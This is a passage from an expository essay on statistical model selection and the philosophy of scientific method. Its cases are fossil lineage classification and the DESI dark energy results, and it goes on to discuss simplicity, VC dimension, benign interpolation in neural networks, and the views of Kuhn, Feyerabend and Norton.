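In statistics, a method can also be called robust if a few extreme observations barely affect it, which is true of the median but not the mean. Steegen et al. describe multiverse analysis as an extension of the common practice of running an analysis with and without outliers, in which every choice is varied in the same way. A method that is robust to outliers can still give results that depend on other choices. In the bus example, the passenger who uses medians still gets opposite answers with and without the closure days.

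Robustness can also mean that a conclusion holds in new settings. A multiverse analysis can't test this because it reuses one data set. In *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty using a stochastic process on quantile functions*, René and Longtin (2024) propose a criterion for models that should still work when someone repeats the experiment later or in another laboratory. Their method estimates how much each model's average prediction error could change between repetitions. They treat this error as more uncertain when the model's predictions match the data less closely. They reject a model only if another is still better after allowing for this uncertainty.

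They tuned the method on more than 24,000 simulated experiments with 16 kinds of variation in conditions. The simulated variation has to resemble the differences between real laboratories, so here too the researcher has to make a judgment that the data do not provide.

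## Two sciences that disagree about the method: fossils and dark energy

In studies of fossils and in studies of dark energy, researchers have compared the same models on the same data and reached different conclusions because they used different methods. These cases show that conflicts between criteria affect actual research. They can't show how common such conflicts are, because people rarely write about data on which every method agrees.

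### Classifying fossil lineages

In 1972, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most evolutionary change happens in short bursts when new species form, and that species otherwise stay much the same. Gradualists think that species change slowly and steadily. To compare the two views, paleobiologists measure a trait, such as tooth width, in fossils from successive layers of rock. They then classify each series of measurements as stasis (no lasting change), directional change (a trend) or a random walk (each step is as likely to go up as down).

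Researchers now have such series for several hundred lineages. *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection* (Sterner and Lidgard, 2024) describes how the methods for classifying them have multiplied. Early studies tested whether a series differed significantly from a random walk, but the tests often missed real patterns. In 2006, Gene Hunt began to fit all three models and select the one that scored best on a version of AIC. Melanie Hopkins and Scott Lidgard later required the best model to beat the second best by a clear margin. Kjetil Voje added tests of whether the data fit the best model's own assumptions, such as constant variance. Michael Cullan and colleagues then developed a method that limits how often the analyst picks the wrong model.

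An invented example shows how such rules can disagree. Suppose a snail's shell widens by an average of 0.05 mm per step over 50 steps between layers, and the steps have a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The average is then 1.77 standard errors from zero. If we treat the standard deviation as known, adding a trend to the random walk raises twice the log-likelihood by 1.77², or 3.1.

| Rule | Gain needed to select a trend | Verdict |
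|---|---|---|
| Lowest AIC | 2 | Directional change |
| Lowest AIC by a margin of at least 2 | 4 | Undecided |
| Test with a 5% false-alarm rate | 3.84 | No significant trend |
| Lowest BIC | 3.91 | Random walk |

Nobody had yet applied BIC to fossil series when Sterner and Lidgard wrote. They report that the methods in use give conflicting results for some real series, but that nobody knows how much this affects the wider debate about punctuated equilibrium.

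### The problem of unequal evidence

Sterner and Lidgard argue that the right method depends on how the candidate models relate to the process that produced the fossils. They distinguish four views:

- One of the candidates is true, at least as a coarse description.
- The true model is missing from the list, but someone could find it and add it.
- Ever larger models come closer and closer to the truth without reaching it.
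- No series of models, however long, contains the truth.

Voje thinks the stasis model is an accurate coarse description of some lineages, so it makes sense to look for the true model and test its assumptions. Hunt and colleagues treat all the models as first approximations, so it is reasonable for them to ask only which one comes closest.

The data can sometimes show which view is right, but often they don't. A test of a model's assumptions may give p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The parametricness index may take an intermediate value, and it can be high even when every candidate model is false, as long as one of them remains the best choice as data accumulate.

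Researchers then rely on general beliefs about nature. The statistician David Cox doubted that nature could have produced data by a process that the investigator can't simulate, a view that favors looking for a true model. The ecologist David Anderson thought that a good model separates information from noise but "never fully represents truth".

Sterner and Lidgard use the term "unequal evidence" for cases where people with the same data and the same candidate models judge the evidence differently because their beliefs about nature differ. Philosophers have usually worried about theories that the evidence supports equally well. In these cases, each researcher may find clearly more support for one model than another, but they disagree about which one.

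The argument convincingly explains how a conflict can arise. It is weaker at explaining why these particular researchers chose their methods, because Sterner and Lidgard partly infer the researchers' beliefs from their own descriptions of their models. Lidgard also co-wrote the paper that required a margin, a later one with Hunt, and the one that controls error rates, so a researcher can evidently switch methods without adopting a new view of nature.

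Beliefs about the truth don't determine the method by themselves either. In the bus example, the true model was always among the candidates, but neither AIC nor BIC was always better.

### Constant or changing dark energy

Observations of exploding stars in the late 1990s showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. In their standard model, its density never changes. The main rival lets the density change by using two extra parameters. It describes dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and sets

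w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The density is constant if w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0, so the standard model is a special case of the rival.

In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps millions of galaxies, published *DESI DR2 Results II*. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a particular distance apart, and the team uses this distance as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded. The team combined its measurements with data on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and with three catalogs of supernovae.

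Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations. They used the DESI team's prior ranges, with all values of w₀ from −3 to 1 and wₐ from −3 to 2 equally likely. The table compares the two analyses, with the BIC column calculated from the gain in fit.

| Data combined with DESI's | Twice the gain in log-likelihood from letting the density change | Significance | BIC selects constant density if there are more than | Bayes factor |
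|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 1.7σ | 10 data points | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| Microwave background | 12.5 | 3.1σ | 520 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| Microwave background, Pantheon+ supernovae | 10.7 | 2.8σ | 210 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| Microwave background, Union3 supernovae | 17.4 | 3.8σ | 6,000 | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| Microwave background, DES-SN5YR supernovae | 21.0 | 4.2σ | 36,000 | 28 to 1 for changing |

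If the density were constant, a gain with a significance of 3.1σ would occur by chance in about one data set in 500. AIC selects a changing density in every row, because the gain always exceeds 4. The other methods disagree in the second row, where the significance test gives fairly strong evidence against a constant density but the Bayes factor slightly favors it.

Which model BIC selects depends on the number of data points. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026) puts that number at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 for combinations dominated by supernovae. With a count in that range, BIC would select a constant density with Pantheon+ and a changing one with DES-SN5YR, and could select either with Union3. But the count is partly the analyst's choice. The DESI team condensed its data on millions of galaxies into 13 distance measurements. If an analyst instead counted a million galaxies as separate observations,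 BIC would select a constant density in every row.

The Bayes factors are lower than the fit alone would suggest because they average the likelihood over the priors. With the microwave background, the changing model gains 6.25 units of log-likelihood, but the log Bayes factor is −0.57, so the averaging lowers the result by 6.8 units. In the three rows with supernovae, it lowers the result by 7.0 to 7.3 units. AIC subtracts 2 units for the same two parameters.

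If both prior ranges were half as wide and still included the values that fit well, the penalty would fall by 1.4 units. With the microwave background data included, odds of 1.8 to 1 in favor of a constant dark energy density would become 2.3 to 1 in favor of a changing one.

Ong and colleagues see this as an instance of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a significance test rejects a simple model that a Bayes factor supports. To check the significance, they simulated a million data sets for DESI's measurements alone, assuming a constant density. The simulations put the chance of a gain as large as the real one at 6.6%, compared with 9.3% from the standard formula. This correction slightly strengthens the evidence against a constant density, so it doesn't explain the disagreement.

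The DESI team also reported the deviance information criterion (DIC), a Bayesian relative of AIC. It favored a changing density by 8.7 when microwave background data were included, a "strong" preference. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) also reports a strong preference by DIC, although full Bayes factors for similar data were close to even, and suggests that DIC's penalty may be too small. In the DESI team's results, the penalty is about 4, the same as AIC's. That is reasonable for a criterion meant for prediction, and too small only if the aim is to judge which model is more probable.

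This conflict arose in cosmology before DESI. Rezaei and Malekjani (2021), in *Comparison Between Different Methods of Model Selection in Cosmology*, used 1,048 supernovae and other measurements to compare a model with constant dark energy density to two models in which the density changes. BIC and Bayes factors favored the constant density, while DIC and ten-fold cross-validation favored the changing ones.

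### How the prior changes the verdict

DESI's data have prompted several analyses that change little or nothing besides the prior. Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, compared a uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to parameter values where a small change would noticeably alter what the instruments measure.

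| Prior | DESI and microwave background | With DES-SN5YR supernovae | With the same supernovae recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, w₀ from −3 to 1, wₐ from −3 to 2 (Ong and colleagues) | 1.8 to 1 for constant | 28 to 1 for changing | 1.3 to 1 for constant |
| Uniform, w₀ from −2 to 0, wₐ from −2 to 2 (Layton and colleagues) | Almost even | 38 to 1 for changing | 1.4 to 1 for changing |
| Jeffreys (Layton and colleagues) | 100,000 to 1 for constant | 250 to 1 for constant | 9,700 to 1 for constant |

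The first two rows differ in their data as well as their prior, because Layton and colleagues left out a small part of the microwave data. The last two rows use the same data. As with the average of 100 bus arrivals, the prior hardly affected the estimates of w₀ and wₐ, but it reversed the conclusion about whether the density changes.

The Jeffreys prior has the advantage of making results less dependent on the ranges. When Layton and colleagues narrowed the ranges for w₀ and wₐ, the log-evidence for the changing model shifted by up to 1.36 units under the uniform prior but only 0.1 under the Jeffreys prior.

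But the stable answer may not be a good one, because the Jeffreys prior gives the most weight to values near w₀ = wₐ = 0, where dark energy would behave like matter and the expansion would not speed up. Astronomers had ruled this out long before DESI, so the model with changing dark energy is penalized for predictions its supporters would not make. Layton and colleagues acknowledge that the prior can put too much weight on extremes, and they don't claim it is the right one.

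Toomey, Montefalcone and colleagues (2025) took their priors from physics in *How Theory-Informed Priors Affect DESI Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, using two theories in which dark energy is a slowly changing field. With data from DESI and the microwave background, the deviation from a constant dark energy density was 3.1σ with uniform priors, 1.8σ with a prior from one theory and 1.3σ with a prior from the other. Simple fields of this kind can hardly produce a w below −1, but the best fit to DESI's data has w below −1 for a long period, so the priors give little weight to the region that fits best. This is sensible if the theories are roughly right, but it could hide a real discovery if they are wrong.

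A prior can also strengthen the case for change. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) lets w vary more freely, with a prior that correlates its values at different times. For DESI and the Union3 supernovae, this gives odds of about 27 to 1 for a changing density, whereas Ong and colleagues found 1.3 to 1 for the same data with the two-parameter formula.

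The data matter as much as the method. The DES-SN5YR supernovae gave the strongest support for a changing dark energy density. However, they conflicted with DESI's measurements if the density was constant, and the extra parameters of a changing-density model could absorb this conflict. After other astronomers recalibrated the same supernovae, most of the support disappeared, as the table shows. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, conclude that claims of a changing density are overstated. The recalibration is good evidence for this conclusion whether one prefers Bayes factors or significance tests, but it does not explain the 3.1σ preference for a changing density that DESI and the microwave background give without any supernovae.

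Whether dark energy changes over time was still an open question in late 2026. Layton and colleagues report that a new supernova catalog, Unite, favors change at 3.1σ but gives only weak evidence for it by Bayes factor. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, presents a catalog of almost 3,000 supernovae as further evidence of change. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

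The dispute differs from the one about fossils. A constant density could be exactly true, while the formula for w is a convenient summary of many theories, and the DESI team says it does not come directly from a physical model. Cosmologists disagree mainly about which values of w₀ and wₐ were plausible beforehand, and whether that should count in the comparison. So people can assess the evidence differently even when they agree about whether one of the candidate models is true.

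### When every candidate is wrong

Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, propose judging two models by which is closer to the true process, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler distance. An evidence function is a statistic that estimates which model is closer, and its chance of favoring the more distant one falls to zero as data accumulate, even if both models are false.

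Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and an analyst compares a model in which the chance of heads is 50% with one in which it is 62%. Both models are wrong, but the fair-coin model is closer to the truth, at a distance of 0.005 per toss compared with 0.010. The analyst can select the model with the higher likelihood, or test the fair coin against the other model with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

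| Tosses | Chance that the fair coin has the higher likelihood | Chance that the test rejects the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 60% | About 25% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

With more data, comparing likelihoods becomes more reliable, but the test becomes almost certain to reject the model closer to the truth in favor of the worse one. Its 5% error rate applies only if the coin is exactly fair. Dennis and colleagues show that tests can fail in the same way with scientific models, which are normally somewhat misspecified.

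They find that consistent criteria such as BIC are evidence functions and AIC is not. In the coin example, the models have no fitted parameters, so AIC and BIC would both compare likelihoods. AIC and BIC differ when one model contains the other, because AIC's chance of adding a useless parameter doesn't shrink toward zero as the sample grows.

Dennis and colleagues give a good reason to use a consistent criterion even if none of the candidate models is true. A paleobiologist who regards stasis and the random walk as approximations could therefore still prefer BIC. Sterner and Lidgard also accept that no definite rule exists for choosing between AIC and BIC when the aim is to pick an approximately true model.

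However, the guarantee applies to large samples, and fossil series are often short. With 100 tosses, the comparison picked the nearer coin only about 60% of the time. Yang's theorem also shows that a consistent criterion predicts less well in the worst case, so it is not the better standard for forecasting.

McAllister (2007), in *Model selection and the multiplicity of patterns in empirical data*, argues that many data sets contain several patterns, each of which is evidence for a different phenomenon. On this view, more than one model is close to the truth. AIC and description length are designed to identify only one, so McAllister concludes that such methods are inadequate.

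For example, a year of hourly temperatures contains both a daily cycle and a seasonal one. An analyst could add a model with both cycles to the candidates, and with this much data, AIC and BIC would select it. This answers McAllister's objection in cases where one model can combine the patterns. But a climatologist who only wants to describe the seasons can reasonably treat the daily cycle as noise and use the smaller model, even though it scores worse on both criteria.

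A fossil lineage may drift for a few layers at a time but stay within the same limits over millions of years. A paleobiologist may then classify its history as a random walk or as stasis, depending on the time span they want to describe.

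## Whether simplicity is a general guide to truth

AIC, BIC and Bayes factors all penalize flexible models, but by different amounts. Scientists also prefer simple theories in fields that make little use of statistics, a preference known as Occam's razor. The statistical criteria might explain why this preference works in general, or might justify it only for noisy data.

### From fitted curves to Copernicus

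Forster and Sober's *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) made the more ambitious case. Philosophers had mostly held that data cannot tell us what kind of curve to fit, so simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory has to decide. Forster and Sober answered that data can help, because Akaike's result lets us estimate how accurately each family of curves will predict, with a penalty for extra parameters. The penalty gives us a reason to prefer simpler families. Forster and Sober thought the same result could explain why scientists favor unified theories and distrust ad hoc ones.

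One of their examples is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets circle the Earth, and Copernicus's, in which they circle the Sun. In a basic Earth-centered model, each planet moves on a small circle whose center moves around a larger one. Predicting a planet's direction in the sky requires two periods, two starting positions and the ratio of the circles' sizes. By this simplified count, five parameters for each of the five planets, plus a period and a starting position for the Sun, make 27 parameters.

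In a Sun-centered model, each of the five planets needs only a period, a starting position and an orbit size relative to the Earth's. Adding the Earth's own period and starting position gives 17 parameters. The Earth-centered model needs ten more because it fits the Earth's yearly motion separately for each planet, using one of that planet's two circles. If the yearly motions are really the same, the ten extra parameters fit measurement errors, which raises the log-likelihood by about five units on the data used for fitting and lowers it by about five on new observations. The Sun-centered model should then predict better.

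### Norton's objection

In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, Norton calls the step from curve fitting to astronomy an "overreach". AIC solves the specific problem of finding a relation hidden by random noise, and Norton argues that the case for Copernicus did not essentially depend on noise.

The history supports this. Ptolemy tied all the yearly motions to the motion of the Sun instead of fitting them separately. With those ties, the simplified Earth-centered model also has 17 parameters and predicts exactly the same directions as the Sun-centered one, so AIC gives the two models the same score. Copernicus's theory still has the advantage of explaining why the ties hold, but AIC cannot measure this.

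Norton also denies that AIC rests on any principle of simplicity, since nothing in its derivation assumes that nature is simple. To show how a penalty can arise without one, Norton fits curves exactly to three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all three, and so do many cubic curves. If we want the data to pick out a single curve, we can score each family by the number of points it hits minus its number of parameters, and require a score of at least zero. Lines score 3 − 2 = 1 and cubics score 3 − 4 = −1. The penalty on cubics comes from requiring a unique curve, not from preferring a simple one. This rule would still give the wrong answer if the true curve were a cubic.

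On this view, scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts. For example, noon seems a simpler arrival time for a bus than 12:01:20, and it is a better guess because people write timetables in round numbers. For an eclipse, noon would be no better a guess than 12:01:20.

Forster and Sober's argument still applies wherever a less unified theory would have to fit its extra parameters to noisy data, which is common in science. In *When is the simpler theory better?*, Sober separates cases that involve model selection from cases where simplicity matters through likelihoods, because the simpler theory can make the observations more probable.

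For example, suppose two students hand in essays with the same five misspellings, each of which has a 1% chance of appearing in any one essay. The match is ten billion times as probable if both students copied a single source as it is if they wrote independently. This is a good reason to prefer one cause to two, but it depends on the fact that people who copy an essay usually copy its mistakes. Norton could accept the conclusion and say that this fact justifies it.

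### Parameter counts and flexibility

Any general argument for simplicity also needs a way to measure it. AIC counts parameters, but the count can be a poor measure of the range of data a model can fit.

A model with one parameter can memorize any number of labels at suitably chosen points. One such model labels a number x "yes" if sin(2πfx) is positive and "no" if it is negative, where f is the only parameter. For x = ½, ¼ and ⅛, setting f to 5.5 gives no, yes, no. The eight values 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 7.5 give all eight possible patterns, because the labels spell out the whole-number part of f in binary. If we add the points 1/16, 1/32 and so on, there is still a value of f that produces each possible pattern.

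A related worry is that the number of parameters depends on how we describe a model. According to Norton, Forster has replied that a new description cannot change the dimension of the parameter space. This is right for ordinary changes of description. For example, a straight line has two parameters whether we use its slope and its height at zero or its heights at two points. But a model with only one dimension can be extremely flexible, as with the sine rule.

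Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, recommends measuring flexibility directly, by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side can do this for three points, if the points don't lie on one line, but not for any set of four. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, while that of the sine rules is infinite. The VC dimension stays the same however we describe the rules, but it applies only to a whole class, so we can't use it to judge whether a single rule is simple.

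### A guarantee that requires a trade-off

Sterkenburg's (2026) sequel, also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses this measure to argue for giving up some fit for simplicity, without assuming that the truth is simple. In its example, an underwater camera photographs whatever swims past, and a program has to learn from labeled pictures to recognize a European sea bass by the size of the object and the brightness of the picture. The argument assumes that the training pictures and all later ones are independent draws from the same source.

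A fixed rule's error rate on the training pictures approaches its true error rate as the number of pictures grows. But the program chooses its rule after seeing the pictures, so the rule may do well on them only by chance. We therefore need the training error to be close to the true error for every rule in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has this property, whatever source the pictures come from, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The margin of error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of pictures.

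If the margin is small, the rule with the lowest training error is probably close to the best in its class. This gives a reason to keep the class small, but a small class may contain no good rule at all. The method of structural risk minimization deals with this by using several classes, usually of increasing VC dimension. It selects the rule with the lowest total of training error and

penalty = c × √((d + ln K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

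where d is the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the rule, K is the number of classes, n is the number of pictures, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and c is a constant. The table shows an invented example with δ = 5% and c = 1.

| VC dimension of the class | Lowest training error | Total with 1,000 pictures | Total with 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 20.4% | 12.8% |
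| 10 | 7% | 18.9% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 4% | 27.3% | 6.3% |

The method picks the middle class when given 1,000 pictures and the largest when given 100,000. In this example, two guarantees hold together with a probability of at least 95%. The true error of the selected rule differs from its training error by at most the penalty for its class. It also exceeds the true error of the best rule in any of the classes by at most twice the penalty for that best rule's class.

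Sterkenburg then argues that we should trade fit for simplicity, because we should want these guarantees and must make that trade to have them for a rich collection of rules.

A theorem in the paper supports the first premise by showing how simply choosing the best fit from a class with infinite VC dimension can fail. Suppose there are twice as many kinds of picture as training pictures. For each kind, a good rule predicts the label correctly two-thirds of the time, and the remaining labels are noise. About 60% of the training pictures will be the only one of their kind, and for a third of these the best-fitting rule learns the wrong label. By a rough calculation, this makes its error rate at least three percentage points higher than the good rule's on average. Collecting more pictures does not solve the problem, because for any number of training pictures there is a source of pictures for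 which it occurs.

The theorem rules out pure fitting, but not every other method without an explicit penalty. Sterkenburg concedes this and mentions cross-validation as a possible exception.

Sterkenburg supports the second premise by arguing that we have reason to want the guarantees even if the truth may be complicated, because the trade can gain us a lot and loses us little. For 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, the table compares the second guarantee with the one we would get by choosing the best fit from the largest class.

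| VC dimension of the smallest class containing the best rule | Margin, compared with fitting the largest class directly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

The margin is smaller in 95 of the 100 cases, and at worst it is only 2% larger. But this helps little if the margin for the largest class was already too wide to be useful. Sterkenburg answers that the analyst can then usually detect the problem because of the first guarantee. If the method selects a rule from a small class, the training error is a good indication of the true error, so a bad rule will have a high training error. If it selects one from a very large class, that is a sign that the classes were badly chosen, and in either case the analyst knows to start again.

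### What remains relative to the chosen models

The guarantees hold for any source of independent data, but the analyst has to choose the classes, their order and any extra weights before seeing the data. Most people would put straight lines before quadratic curves, but an analyst could begin with a small set of strange curves and get guarantees of the same form. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer lines to quadratics.

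The guarantees improve when an analyst commits in advance to a class of rules that can fit few patterns, even if the rules themselves are complicated. Suppose the analyst writes down ten extremely complicated rules in advance. Ten rules can label at most three points in every possible way, so the VC dimension of this class is at most 3. That is no more than the VC dimension of straight lines, so the guarantee is at least as good. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978 and described the role of simplicity in such arguments as "only incidental".

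Norton would say that the order of the classes works only if it matches the facts, and for accuracy this is largely true. If none of the early classes contains a good rule, the method will need a lot of data or will predict badly. But Sterkenburg is right that the method's guarantees can make it a good strategy even for someone who doesn't know whether the order matches the facts. This defends a way of using simplicity for prediction, but it gives no reason to think that simple theories are more likely to be true. It also doesn't help with Copernicus, since nobody was drawing independent samples from a fixed source.

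### Networks that fit their data perfectly

Large neural networks are a hard test for all these views. They often have far more adjustable numbers, called weights, than training examples. Many networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well, which is called benign interpolation. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines whether simplicity can explain it.

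In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, although there was nothing to learn and they could only guess on new pictures. The same networks predicted well after training on the real labels. Because the training procedure can fit random labels, it is not confined to a small, simple part of what a network could express. The VC dimension therefore cannot explain the good predictions. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual techniques for trading fit for simplicity, and the networks predicted only slightly worse.

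Parameter counts do even worse here. Suppose a network with a million weights learns to sort 50,000 pictures into ten categories and gives every correct label a probability close to 1. Its log-likelihood is close to 0, so its AIC is about 2,000,000. A model that gives each category a 10% chance for every picture has no parameters and an AIC of about 230,000. AIC would therefore select guessing over a network that may recognize most new pictures. This use of AIC is invalid because its derivation assumes many more observations than parameters, but many modern networks do not meet that condition. The penalty in structural risk minimization fails as well. If the VC dimension is also about a million, the margin of error is about 450 percentage points with c = 1, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

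More parameters can improve prediction. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues increased the size of several kinds of model, including neural networks. The error on new data first fell, then rose through ordinary overfitting as the models approached the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. As the models grew beyond that size, the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note a dispute about it. Alicia Curth and colleagues found that the second fall disappears for some models other than neural networks if we count the parameters effectively in use, but they did not study deep networks.

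The bus example shows how a perfect fit can be harmless. The three-day cycle fits the record perfectly but forecasts new days badly. A timetable that lists the three recorded times for their dates and noon for every other date also fits perfectly, but it forecasts new days exactly as well as always predicting noon. Peter Bartlett and colleagues found a similar structure in simplified networks. The network learns the sum of a smooth part, which predicts well, and narrow spikes, which fit the noise in the training data and barely affect other cases.

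Many functions fit the training data perfectly, so the result depends on which one the training procedure finds. For example, suppose one observation has two features, both equal to 1, and an outcome of 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it. In linear models of this kind, the standard training method, started from zero, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is (1, 1). A larger model has more functions that fit perfectly, and some of them may be smoother than any in the smaller model. This could explain why the error falls again.

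Belkin calls this preference for smooth functions "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Others see it as the preference for short descriptions that defenders of Solomonoff induction cite. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling it Occam's razor hides a gap in the explanation. Older theorems connect the simplicity of a class of functions to a small difference between training error and true error. The new accounts concern the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language or parameters we use to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for it. A theorem of the old kind can't cover these cases. If 10% of the labels are unavoidably noisy, a network with no training errors still has a true error of at least 10%, so the difference stays at 10% or more however much data the network was trained on.

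The closest rival is a set of guarantees for individual networks that can be compressed into a short description. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds of this kind in 2022. But the bounds are informative only if a compressible network fits the data, which depends on the data. Lotfi and colleagues themselves appeal to the large amount of structure in real data sets.

These networks weaken the second premise of the argument for structural risk minimization, because people can get excellent predictions without a guarantee. They do not refute the argument, which is about what we must do to have a guarantee. They also support part of Norton's view, since the success of preferring smooth functions seems to depend on facts about the data.

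Some of those facts concern particular kinds of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have distinctive statistical patterns, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Damien Teney and colleagues report that standard networks' bias toward simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data. Researchers therefore have less reason to rely on that bias when working with tables than with images.

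## The philosophical dispute over a general method

Philosophers were arguing about a general scientific method long before statisticians had criteria such as AIC. They have mostly discussed choices between whole theories, such as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's, where there may be no likelihood to calculate. Philosophers in this dispute often reject different claims. For example, one who thinks no rule can choose a theory from the data alone may still believe that science has fixed standards, or that good procedures exist for a stated goal.

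### Kuhn's five values

Critics of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) accused Kuhn of reducing the choice between theories to "mob psychology". Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) replies that scientists share at least five criteria for a good theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters.
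- Scope: it explains much more than the observations it was designed for.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new discoveries.

These criteria leave room for disagreement because each is imprecise and they often conflict. In the sixteenth century, consistency with accepted physics favored Ptolemy, since that physics relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Accuracy favored neither side until Johannes Kepler revised Copernicus's system, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. The two systems were about equally simple for calculating a planet's position, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain the general pattern of the motions.

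Even in accuracy, one theory can be better in some respects and its rival in others. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory, in which burning releases a substance, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree without breaking any rule.

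Kuhn concluded that two scientists can accept the same criteria, weight them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational. If he was right, there is no rule for choosing between theories from the data alone. But he regarded the criteria themselves as standard in science, which partly supports the claim that science has fixed standards.

Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that how to weight criteria is a more basic problem than imprecision. We can split an ambiguous criterion into separate ones, such as ease of calculation and economy of circles, but that leaves more criteria to weight.

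Norton objects to calling the criteria "values". As *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* points out, if two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but people can legitimately hold different values. The word therefore suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. Norton has a point, since whether simple theories tend to be accurate in a given field is a question of fact. But how much to care about scope compared with accuracy is harder to treat as a question of fact, and Kuhn's argument needs only disagreements about how to weigh the criteria.

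### Feyerabend's historical argument

Paul Feyerabend argued from history that no rule of method holds in every case. His main example in *Against Method* (1975) is Galileo's defense of a moving Earth. A stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, which many people took as proof that the Earth stands still, because they expected a moving Earth to leave the stone behind. A rule to reject any theory that conflicts with observation would have ruled out Copernicus's theory. Galileo instead kept the theory and changed the account of motion, so that the stone shares the tower's motion.

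Nola and Sankey (2000), in *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend*, discuss the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that scientists may rescue a theory from a failed prediction only by adding a hypothesis that makes the theory more testable. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Nobody could see such a shift, so Copernicus's theory survived only on the assumption that the stars are very far away.

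That assumption was right, but astronomers took about three hundred years to observe the shift. The best instruments of the sixteenth century measured angles to about one minute of arc, and even the nearest star shifts by only about a fortieth of that. Feyerabend objects that Popper's rule needs a time limit, because without one people could defend any rescue of a theory indefinitely, yet a limit of two centuries would have rejected this correct assumption.

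Nola and Sankey explain that Feyerabend aimed the slogan "anything goes" at opponents who insist on a universal principle, though many readers take it as advice to scientists. Feyerabend himself thought that science has many rules, each suited to some situations and open to exceptions. He therefore denied that science has fixed standards or that a data-only rule exists, but he could accept that good procedures exist for particular goals.

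The historical cases are strong evidence against rules without exceptions, but much weaker evidence against a rule that is only supposed to work most of the time. AIC, for example, keeps a useless parameter about 16% of the time, and one such mistake does not refute it. A few famous episodes in which breaking a rule worked don't show that the rule is unreliable. To show that, we would need to know how often following the rule went wrong and how the alternatives did.

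### Norton's material theory

Norton also denies that any rule of induction applies everywhere, but he bases this on his material theory of induction rather than on history. According to that theory, facts about the subject are what justify an inference from some cases to others.

Norton compares two inferences of the same form. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all samples do. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't conclude that all wax does. The inference about bismuth is good because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, while the word "wax" covers many different mixtures. The form of the inference can't explain the difference. Norton's *Simplicity in Model Selection* applies the same idea to simplicity.

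The no-free-lunch theorems fit this view, because they show that any rule using only the data will do badly in some situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that discussions of these theorems, like Hume's argument about induction, assume that our methods need a general guarantee that the world is suited to induction. Norton's theory drops this assumption, since it holds that each inference needs only the facts that bear on it.

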